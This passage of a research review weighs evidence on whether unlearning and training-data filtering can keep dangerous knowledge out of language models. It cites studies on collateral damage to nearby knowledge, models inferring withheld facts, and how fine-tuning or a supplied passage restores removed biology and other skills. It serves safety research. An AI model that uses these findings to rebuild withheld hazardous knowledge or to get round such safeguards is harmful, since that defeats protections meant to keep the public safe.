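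A scientific subject would combine all these problems. Yang suggests how removing a result and everything that leads to it might work outside mathematics. In physics, researchers would remove an established equation and ask the model to derive it from more fundamental laws. In biology, they would remove a known interaction between two proteins and ask the model to work it out from their structures. Each case would need a carefully built list of what to remove and a reliable way to check the answer. Yang proposes starting with theorems and algorithms because a computer can check them.

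Building the list is likely to be the hardest part. The facts about Ron and Ginny come from seven books, but facts about how proteins behave are spread over textbooks, databases and many thousands of papers, and researchers add more every week. Nobody has a complete set of rules for combining these facts. A cut protects a fact only if it crosses every path to that fact, including any that nobody has noticed.

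The comparison with families can also exaggerate how often a removed fact follows from those that were kept. Almost every family relationship follows from others, but many scientific facts could be learned only by measurement. If no set of retained facts implies a measured value, the minimal set contains only that value and the necessary loss is zero. Premise 1 then gives no reason to expect the fact to come back.

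### Damage to nearby knowledge in biology

The available measurements for science record how much related knowledge a model loses when a developer unlearns a dangerous subject, and that loss is mostly accidental damage. They don't identify which facts imply which. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed of these measurements for biology. They took 584 topics from the biology questions in WMDP, the proxy test for dangerous knowledge, and collected Wikipedia articles for each topic, from the most closely related to progressively less related ones. A language model used these articles to write about 353,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on the questions before and after applying each of eight unlearning methods.

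All eight methods did the most damage close to the unlearned topics. For nearly all of them the damage faded with distance, though for some it was large everywhere. Each method's pattern was nearly the same across four families of models, with 7 to 34 billion weights, so the damage pattern seems to depend much more on the method than on the model.

The unlearned models also did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts in place. This is a problem for removal in two ways. The model loses some harmless biology, and it keeps much of the knowledge nearest to the target, where one would expect to find supporting facts. The evidence that supporting facts survive is indirect, because the researchers measured distance by the similarity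 of articles, not by logical dependence. For example, by one version of that measure, the nearest neighbour of the herbicide Agent Orange is a music album of the same name.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) measured how much ordinary virology knowledge a model loses when hazardous biology knowledge is removed. They asked Qwen2.5-14B questions without multiple-choice options. The representation-scrambling method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP reduced correct answers on the WMDP biology questions from 43% to 8%, and on ordinary virology questions from 34% to 25%. NPO reduced the two figures to 3% and 5%, so it removed virology almost as thoroughly as the hazardous material. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival approach that keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and trains it to refuse, but they tuned each unlearning method for the best balance between safety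 and usefulness.

They also summarized a model's internal numbers for each question in two dimensions, and 43% of the virology questions fell within the region that held 90% of the WMDP biology questions. A method that acts on that whole region will affect both sets of questions. But the summary discards most of the model's thousands of dimensions, and questions that overlap in two dimensions may be separable in the others.

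The best counter-evidence so far relies on that possibility. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) starts with harmless questions closely matched to the hazardous ones, for example about fixing a security flaw instead of exploiting it. The method finds the directions in a layer's internal numbers that the harmless questions mainly use, then changes the weights only in ways that have no effect along those directions. This left plenty of room for changes, because in the edited layers an average of only 8% of the available dimensions accounted for 95% of the activity that the harmless questions produced.

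On Qwen3.5-4B, this cut the share of hazardous requests the model complied with from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the matched harmless questions. On Gemma-3-4B the share fell much less, from 30.6% to 23.3%, and a quicker version of the method lowered that model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%. All four models in the experiments had only 3 or 4 billion weights.

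If the approach works on larger models, it will prevent much of the accidental damage, and developers will have less reason to fear that unlearning dangerous virology will also remove ordinary virology. It will not reduce the necessary loss. If a method leaves the model's answers to every matched harmless question unaffected, the model also keeps whatever those answers imply about the hazardous questions. Removing a dangerous fact more precisely therefore leaves more of its supporting facts in the model.

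## Whether models infer what their training left out

A model that keeps all the supporting facts may still never put them together, just as a reader can know every clue in a detective story and not see who did it. Premise 2 is about what models actually infer, which may be less than the deductive closure of their knowledge, meaning everything they could deduce from it in principle. A model might make the inference during training, as evidence from many documents builds up in its weights. It might also make it while answering a question, either silently or in reasoning it writes out first. Models combine facts far more reliably in writing than silently.

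### Evidence scattered through the training data

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) frames its experiments as a test of censoring training data. If a developer deletes every statement of a hazardous fact from the training texts, other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, may still contain hints of it. The researchers tested whether a model could piece a fact together from such hints during training and later state or use it, with no written reasoning and no hints in its context.

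They further trained two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on documents that each contained one piece of evidence about a hidden fact. In one task, the hidden facts were the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each city had a code name, such as City 50337, and the training examples gave distances and compass directions between it and known cities. One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so no nearby city revealed the answer. The distances also included random error so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

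After training on about 5,000 examples per city, ten copies of GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked what people eat in the unnamed city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57%. The other four tasks involved numbers and logic.

| Task | What a training example contained | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
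|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction from a code-named city to a known one | Which city it is | Right city named 56% of the time |
| Coins | Flips of a named coin | How often it lands heads | Low accuracy, but the answers separated 70% coins from 80% coins in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | One input and output of a code-named function | The function, such as "add 14" | Most simple functions stated correctly, more complex ones often not |
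| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, though above the baseline |
| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of several hidden variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | The value of each variable | Average probability of 80% on the correct value |

The models seem to have inferred these facts during training. When the researchers instead gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the same examples in its context, it did worse on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. No single training document identified the city, so a developer who checked the documents one at a time would have found nothing to remove.

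GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, so the ability may grow with scale. But the conditions were very favourable, because thousands of examples in a consistent format all pointed to the same few facts. Real hints would be rare and mixed with irrelevant text. GPT-3.5 was also weak at combining two things it had inferred, beating the baseline by only 6% on questions that chained two hidden functions together. Treutlein and colleagues judged that the models of the time were unlikely to manage such inferences where safety was at stake, because these would be much more complex.

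Recognising something is also different from discovering it. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to match a code name to it. A model that had lost all knowledge of a dangerous technique would have nothing to match the hints to. The tests with functions come closer to discovery because the models also learned functions like "add 883", which ordinary text rarely contains, though they already understood addition.

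Later experiments have mostly tested what models infer about how they should behave. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to pick the risky option when given two and, when asked, described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act in general as if it came from that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training data to interpret later examples. Training evidently teaches models more than any one document states, but a broad trait such as liking risk is much easier to infer than a missing step in a technical procedure.

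### Combining two facts silently

A model that has to answer at once must do all its reasoning in a single pass through its layers. If it can write out its working first, each intermediate result becomes part of the context, and the next step can use it.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, measured the difference with invented facts. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and generally answered correctly when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on 243 such pairs of facts, even though their training had included two-step questions with answers for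 450 other pairs.

The researchers tried storing the first fact in earlier layers than the second, and training the model to represent "Hay" internally while it processed the question, but neither helped. Putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt did help, and Llama 3 8B could then sometimes combine them without writing out the steps. The same model also answered about 20% of questions correctly when only one of the facts was invented. For example, it might be taught that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, having already learned who created Scala.

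Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model's internal representation of a name when it produces that name as an answer differs from the one it needs to look up something else about the name. Writing the name down would solve this, since the model then reads it like any other input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports a similar explanation using a small model trained from scratch on symbols, and proposes a looped design that makes the representations in different layers match.

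This gives data filtering a modest advantage. Filters remove the documents that cover a dangerous subject as a whole, which are also the most likely to bring its parts together. The parts then remain mainly in separate documents, and models are worst at combining separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found an even stricter version of this limit. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training text also included statements that combined two facts, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. Models trained without these combined statements answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-step questions. The best mix of combined statements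 raised two-step accuracy to 76% on new questions about the people who appeared in them, but left it at about 1% for everyone else. The models had apparently learned associations about particular people and no general way to chain facts.

Karmim and colleagues argue that larger models would not fix this, because size cannot make up for something missing from the training text. Their own models had at most 774 million weights. In November 2026, *Physics of Language Models* reported on models with up to 8 billion weights, each trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt contained every fact needed: three people's birth years, and three statements that somebody else was born in the same year as one of them. All the models reported directly stated years almost without error. When the year took two steps to work out, guessing would give 33%, and only the largest models of the standard transformer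 design did clearly better, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

Much larger models can do more. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions that combine unrelated real facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) Hardly any document would contain both facts together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

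| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised the reported scores for Opus and Gemini. The numbers carry no information but give the model more tokens to compute over. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's written reasoning cannot be fully switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong and allowed for a small chance that some reasoning had stayed hidden. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

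So the failure in small models is not a permanent limit, and newer models will probably manage longer chains of inference. But useful technical knowledge can depend on dozens of steps, far more than two or three.

### Combining facts in writing

A model's weak silent reasoning limits a user only if something prevents the model from writing out its reasoning. No model could combine the facts about Russ and Hay silently, but combining them in writing was easy. The strongest models now routinely write out their reasoning, and whoever runs the model may be able to read it.

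That question was also easy because it gave the steps, which were to find the spouse and then the birthplace. Someone who asks for missing knowledge usually cannot give the steps, so the model has to decide which of the many things it knows are relevant. This may be the harder part of premise 2. If so, it would explain why the small models that Zhao and colleagues tested could use a described algorithm much more often than they could reinvent it.

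After unlearning, removed content often reappears in reasoning models' working, which might seem to show this search succeeding. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) scrambled the representations of hazardous material in a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. The model's final answers to the WMDP questions suggested that it had lost the knowledge, but in 19.7% of cases its written working still contained relevant information, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right one. Making the model skip its working, or discouraging words such as "wait" that mark reconsideration, did not reliably prevent this.

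These results are better evidence of incomplete removal than of rebuilding. The model had learned the material before the researchers tried to erase it, and the method they used tends to hide knowledge, so working through the questions may have brought out what was still in the weights. The model may have inferred some answers, particularly where it eliminated wrong options, but the experiment could not separate inference from recall.

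Suppressing a model's written reasoning steps without damaging the model has also proved hard. NPO, the gentler variant of gradient ascent, reduced a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores to zero on three difficult tests of mathematics and science. Wang, Fan and colleagues designed a method to suppress these steps while preserving the model's ability to reason. When *REDaCT* tested that method on facts about fictional authors, the model's reasoning broke down on at least 95% of prompts about the authors it was meant to forget, often into endless repetition.

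*REDaCT* avoids the breakdown with a detector that checks each sentence of the model's reasoning. When the detector finds a leak, the system cuts the text at that point and steers the model towards an answer such as "I don't know". This prevented almost all leaks, but it does not change the weights. It therefore does not produce a model that reasons normally but cannot make one particular inference, which would be difficult according to the forum argument.

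### Models that have read only old text

It is easier to tell whether a model derived an idea or remembered it if the model was trained only on old text, because that text contains nothing people discovered later. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest such model they knew of in April 2026. The model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff date acts as a very broad data filter that removes everything written about digital computers but keeps the earlier mathematics and engineering.

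Training a model from scratch in this way is expensive, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that the much cheaper alternative, asking a modern model to pretend that the year is 1930, does not reliably keep later knowledge out of the answers.

For comparison, the team trained a modern twin on recent web text. The twin has the same design as talkie and used the same amount of computation, according to the project's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The two did about equally well on basic language and number tasks, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. About half of that gap disappeared when the team dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

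Some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with missing knowledge. All the old text came from scanned pages, and the scans contain many errors. In a separate experiment using the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. The comparison with the twin therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from missing knowledge alone.

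The closest thing to a published result on a later invention is a programming test. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. These models solved far fewer problems than modern models, though performance improved slowly with model size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, a model was shown a program that encoded a message by moving each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but almost everything else in the decoder came from the examples in the prompt.

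The team also proposed testing whether such models could arrive at inventions and discoveries from after the cutoff, including a helicopter patented in 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for photocopying. They published no results from these tests. They measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to their model, and events after 1930 were more surprising, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted a second world war was unlikely. These results provide little evidence about premise 2, because wars and elections do not follow from earlier facts the way a theorem does.

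Even a cutoff date is hard to enforce, though it is a much clearer rule than one against "dangerous" material. The Decoder lists some of the ways later knowledge gets into the training data: a 1925 book may have a preface from 1960, a library catalogue may give the wrong date, and editors add footnotes. Talkie's developers built a classifier to catch such text, yet an earlier version of the model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-weight version learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

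Leaks like these could make a model seem to have discovered something it had only read. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) therefore tests historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and treats correct answers about events after the cutoff as a sign of leakage. This test can detect that a model has read about famous later events, but it may miss a stray sentence about a technical idea. To support a claim that a model rediscovered an idea, researchers would need to search its training text for that idea.

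Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model limited to what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. This is a good test because many of the parts already existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew of a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not fully explain. If a model succeeded without any later knowledge leaking into its training data, that would be very strong evidence that models can rebuild difficult knowledge from its parts.

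A failure would be hard to interpret, because so little old text exists to train on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. A model far weaker than the best ones of 2026 would then have to solve one of the hardest problems in the history of physics.

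A smaller project, Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, tries an easier version of the problem. The model was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, with additional training on physics. It receives experimental observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and has to reason about why the old theory fails. This exercise is useful, but it tests only part of a discovery, because somebody has already made the measurements and picked out the ones that matter. Rewarding a model for good answers can also pass on modern ideas about what a good answer looks like. Levine and colleagues acknowledge a similar effect in talkie, whose conversational training used a modern model as the judge.

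### Mathematics and the need for experiments

Open problems in mathematics can test whether a model infers what its training left out without the need for a historical cutoff, because no training text contains their solutions. A model that solves one must have derived the answer. The same model could probably also re-prove a known theorem that a developer had erased from it, provided the developer left the rest of its mathematical knowledge in place.

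Derivation works best in mathematics, for two reasons. First, a theorem follows from axioms and earlier results, so a model that has those needs no other information. Second, the model, or a program working with it, can check each step. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checking, the whole derivation will be correct only about 36% of the time. If a checker catches each wrong step, the model can retry until it gets the step right, which mostly takes computing time. Software has much of the same advantage, because running a program can show whether it works.

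When only an experiment can settle a question, the known facts may leave several answers open. In the example of the unnamed city, a single distance from Sydney places the city somewhere on a huge circle, and reasoning alone can't identify it as Paris. Further distances would identify it, but someone has to measure them. Similarly, a model may be able to list the plausible ways in which two proteins interact without being able to tell which is correct.

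Even general relativity depended on both kinds of check. Astronomers had already measured the drift in Mercury's orbit, so Einstein could confirm with pen and paper that the theory explained it. The theory also predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, but astronomers couldn't test that until the eclipse of 1919.

Experiments also make mistakes slower and more expensive to find. A proof checker can reject a wrong step in seconds, but a laboratory may need weeks to test one biological guess. If the test fails, the guess may be wrong or the experiment may have been done badly. A model can still help a great deal by narrowing a thousand possibilities to ten, but the user needs the equipment to run those ten experiments and enough skill to tell a wrong guess from a badly run test.

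## How long withheld training data delays a capability

According to premise 3, rebuilding removed knowledge takes few resources, and fewer as models improve. One way to test this is to measure how long removal delays a capability. If a model trained this year on filtered data is only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model was three years ago, the filter has set it back three years. Researchers have measured such delays in computation, in additional training text, and in how far a model has progressed at everything else. Some of their results seem to conflict, because filtering appears both to work better and to matter less as models improve.

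### Further training on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues first had to show that their filtered models lacked the relevant biology knowledge. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, but always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so a model can do fairly well without any knowledge of biology. The researchers therefore added 1,076 fill-in questions. They tested each possible answer separately, without showing the model the options together, and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Filtered models scored at about chance on these questions. These models showed no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects outside biology, even when the filter had removed 8 to 9% of all documents.

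The team then trained the models further on biology papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. In earlier work, safeguards added to a finished model had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much training as the best of those safeguards. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's representation of unwanted material. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed.

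O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, but this failed. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false content and mixed the results into the training data. This seemed to slow later learning of the real material slightly, but it often raised filtered models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

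Finding 300 million tokens of suitable text is probably harder than training on them. They amount to only 0.055% of the text the models originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of such a run below $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect good text to be the scarcer resource, and note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. That figure includes writing the test questions, so the papers alone would have cost less. But the WMDP papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which someone might need rare expertise just to recognise.

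### The open-book test

A user who has the right passage can put it in the model's context instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert working alone and trivial for one who could read the abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the abstract was in the context. For questions of this kind, filtering causes no delay once the user has the passage.

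The open-book questions test reading comprehension, because each abstract contains the answer. Many technical documents are written for readers who already know the field, and a model trained without any data on that field might use them much less effectively than an unfiltered model would. The open-book questions can't measure how large that disadvantage is.

Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, which filtering does poorly, but filtering holds up much better under further training. None of the combinations of methods the team tried withstood further training and a supplied passage together.

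### A slowdown measured in computation

Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data and expressed the delay as an amount of computation. For some models, they removed every document that was mainly medical, and for others they removed only the medical tokens within each document.

The finer filter makes sense because medical knowledge is scattered. By the researchers' labelling, only about 23% of their training documents contained no medical tokens. Their document filter classed 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It therefore removed a lot of harmless text and missed medical remarks in documents about other subjects.

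To calculate the slowdown, Rathi and Radford first plotted how well unfiltered models of different sizes predicted medical papers against the computation used to train them. For each filtered model, they then found the point on that line with the same prediction error:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same error

A slowdown of 30 means that a filtered model took 30 times as much computation to train as an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. At the largest model size, the slowdown was roughly 30 for document filtering and about 7,000 for token filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

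The difference also showed in the models' answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described contaminated food, while one of the token-filtered models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is uncertain, partly because it appears to rest on extrapolating the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one trained. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew with roughly the square of size. The largest model had 30 times as many weights as the smallest and therefore used only about 900 times as much computation. The figure also applies only to predicting medical text, and nobody has shown that a model's ability to perform medical tasks falls behind by the same factor.

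The size of the slowdown depends heavily on how well the developer filters. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled tokens at random, even a small increase in the error rate noticeably reduced the slowdown. A developer can compensate by setting the filter to remove anything doubtful, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

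### Confining knowledge to part of the model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the problem of labelling errors. Their method leaves the unwanted text in the training data but reserves a small part of the model for it. Training on passages labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights. The reserved part is switched off during training on passages labelled as harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

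The advantage is that once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled passages on the unwanted subject mostly change the weights there too. In one test, researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and then tried to remove the Spanish. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read fewer than a million tokens of it. With a plain filter, all 144 million would have taught the model Spanish. The share of unlabelled Spanish that leaked into the rest of the model fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

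In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They then measured how much more biology text each version needed before it predicted biology as well as a model with nothing removed.

| Method of removal | Further biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Scrambling representations after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
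| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to a reserved part | 92 million tokens |

The new method delayed the capability as long as the strictest filter did, without losing knowledge of three neighbouring subjects. It used about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. The researchers measured only prediction error, because models this small cannot answer the WMDP questions well enough to give meaningful scores. They also expect their method to be as vulnerable as filtering to a user who supplies the missing knowledge in the context.

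### Withholding one skill at a time

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) was designed to measure how much a model learns about a missing subject from the rest of its training data, which none of the experiments above shows. It tests narrow skills with clear right answers. In most of its experiments, the relevant text stayed in the training data, but the model was not trained to predict the tokens that exercised the skill. For example, a chess model still read games that included replies to check, but it was not trained to predict those replies.

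The models were compared at equal general progress, measured by their error in predicting everything except the withheld skill. Otherwise, a difference in overall quality between the filtered and unfiltered models could be mistaken for an effect of the missing data.

| Training data | A withheld skill | One of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Chess games | Getting out of check | The model ranked legal replies well but often ignored the check |
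| Othello games | Passing when no move is possible | It learned the skill within about eight steps once training on it resumed |
| Molecules written as text | Closing a ring of atoms | It gave the right symbol a probability of 0.04% before training on the skill resumed and 36% two steps later |
| Nested brackets | Closing the right bracket | The skill arrived late, by an amount the researchers' basic formula predicted poorly |
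| Web text | Matching a verb to its subject | The data needed to learn the skill fell about tenfold for each set amount of progress |

The chess results show most clearly what a model can and can't learn indirectly. A model with 64 million weights that had never trained on getting out of check learned from the rest of chess which replies to check were good, but mostly didn't learn that it had to reply. In positions where the king was in check, it gave about half of its probability to moves that were illegal only because they left the king there, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Among the legal replies, its top choice matched the human player's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% for guessing.

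Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check occurred, which is closer to real data filtering, and got a similar result. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the played move first among the legal replies 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for fully trained models.

Part of what the models learned came from closely related positions, where moving a piece would expose the king to attack. When the researchers withheld those as well, the contribution of the remaining data fell by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, depending on group size. This fits premise 1, since the related positions are ordinary chess and removing them would damage the model's general play.

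The models were much worse at applying a partial lesson to new cases. After about 3,000 examples of replies to a knight's check, a small model gave 90% of its probability to legal moves in such positions, up from 57%. A knight's check can't be blocked, so these examples never showed a piece blocking a check. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability the model gave to legal moves fell from 39% to 35%, whereas a person who understood why check matters would have applied the lesson there too.

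### The formula for the delay

For chess, Marosi and Antal could predict the effect of withholding some of the examples from two models, one trained on all of them and one on none. They worked in odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. If f is the share of examples kept, then at equal general progress

odds with share f = f × (odds with all) + (1 − f) × (odds with none)

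They summarise the help a model gets from the rest of its data in a number τ, measured against what the skill's own examples add. The formula then becomes

odds with share f / odds with all = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 late in training. A model trained on none of the examples therefore had about 13% of the fully trained model's odds early on and about 1.5% late in training. A model trained on a tenth of the examples had 22% early on and 11% late in training.

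With these ratios, a model trained without the examples can improve and still fall further behind the fully trained model. If the fully trained model's odds of a legal reply rise from 4 to 1 (80%) to 50 to 1 (98%), the other model's odds rise from about 0.52 (34%) to 0.74 (43%). The model without examples has become better at chess in general and somewhat better at replying to check, but the gap has grown from 46 to 55 percentage points.

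The formula also worked in a 7-billion-weight model that received corrections on only 30% of the statements giving a country's capital. For most other skills it needed extra numbers fitted to the results, so it isn't yet a general law. In chess, keeping 10% of the examples delayed the skill by a similar amount of general progress in models with 9.7 million weights and in models with 3 billion. This similarity would let a developer estimate a filter's effect on a large model from cheap experiments on small ones.

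### When the missing data come back

Marosi and Antal then resumed training on the withheld skill at various points and counted the tokens a model needed to reach a fixed standard. The most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the tokens that a model starting from nothing needs, or 3 to 7.5% counting a short preparatory phase. The number of tokens fell steeply with general progress, which they measured by how well a model trained with nothing withheld would do at the same stage. Beyond a certain point, each time that model's odds of success rose 2.7-fold, the withheld skill took about a tenth as much data to learn in chess and web text, and about a quarter as much in molecular strings.

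To test whether models that already played chess learned the rule faster only because they had trained for longer, the researchers made a control rule by shuffling the names of the moves in one fixed way, so that each correct reply to check became an arbitrary other move. Models trained from scratch learned the true and shuffled rules equally fast, to within 6%. Models that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the shuffled rule as for the true one. Much of the reduction in data therefore came from what they had learned about chess.

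Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored close to the bottom on a withheld skill, to see whether test scores predicted which model would learn it with less data. Predictions based on test scores were right 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Predictions based on a measure of general progress were right 85% of the time. Two filtered models could therefore both score at chance on WMDP even if one needed much less data than the other to learn the withheld knowledge.

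The delay also depended on how the skill had been removed. Chess models that had never learned to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it, for example through unlearning. This agrees with the other comparisons of filtering and unlearning, although filtering had little or no advantage for subject-verb agreement in web text.

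The largest of these experiments used a 7-billion-weight model and the programming language Rust. A filter left only 3% of the usual Rust documents in the training text. The resulting model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same general progress. Of the short programs the filtered model wrote, 18% would compile, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. The researchers then continued training on unfiltered text. The filtered model closed half of the gap in predicting terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After 500 million tokens, an eighth of its original training, 37% of its programs compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model after the same extra training.

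The 2.1% figure understates how much Rust the model needed, because it excludes the Rust that the filter missed, which the model had already read. Including that text, the model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model when it had closed half the gap. Twelve smaller models are better evidence, because the researchers had removed every document they could identify on astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of them closed half the gap with between 1.9% and 7.5% of the usual amount of text on the subject. These are single runs, but they are consistent with the chess results.

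Rust ability was far easier to rebuild than biology knowledge was in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Marosi and Antal point out that the biology models' additional training was only 0.055% of their original training, while the Rust model's was up to 13%. But those percentages count all text. Only about 0.2% of ordinary web text is Rust, so the Rust model was trained on roughly a million tokens of Rust, while the biology models were trained on 300 million tokens of biology.

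The difference between the subjects may be a better explanation. Rust shares most of its ideas with other programming languages, so a model that knows those languages has little left to learn. The biology questions test knowledge of particular findings, and a model has to read each one somewhere. If that is right, premise 3 is much stronger for software than for biology. Premise 2 is also stronger for software.

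### Why the gap can widen while the cost falls

Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better as models grow, while Marosi and Antal found that general progress substitutes for the missing data. The first finding is about the gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model while the data stay out, and the second is about how much data must be put back to close that gap. Similarly, a linguist who doesn't study Portuguese falls further behind a colleague who studies it every day, but the more Spanish and Italian the linguist learns in the meantime, the faster a Portuguese course will go.

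Marosi and Antal show that one account can explain both trends. As a model progresses, the rest of its data contributes less relative to the skill's own examples, so the gap widens, but the model also has less left to learn from those examples. Rathi and Radford's results also contain both trends, since their larger filtered models caught up using a smaller share of their original training text.

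That share can mislead, however, because larger models usually train on more text. Glarou and Jaggi measured the absolute amount of additional medical text a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. They tested both filtering alone and filtering combined with their method of suppressing medicine during training.

| Weights | Original training text (approximate) | Needed after filtering alone | Needed after filtering and suppression |
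|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.13 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 10 billion | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 21 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

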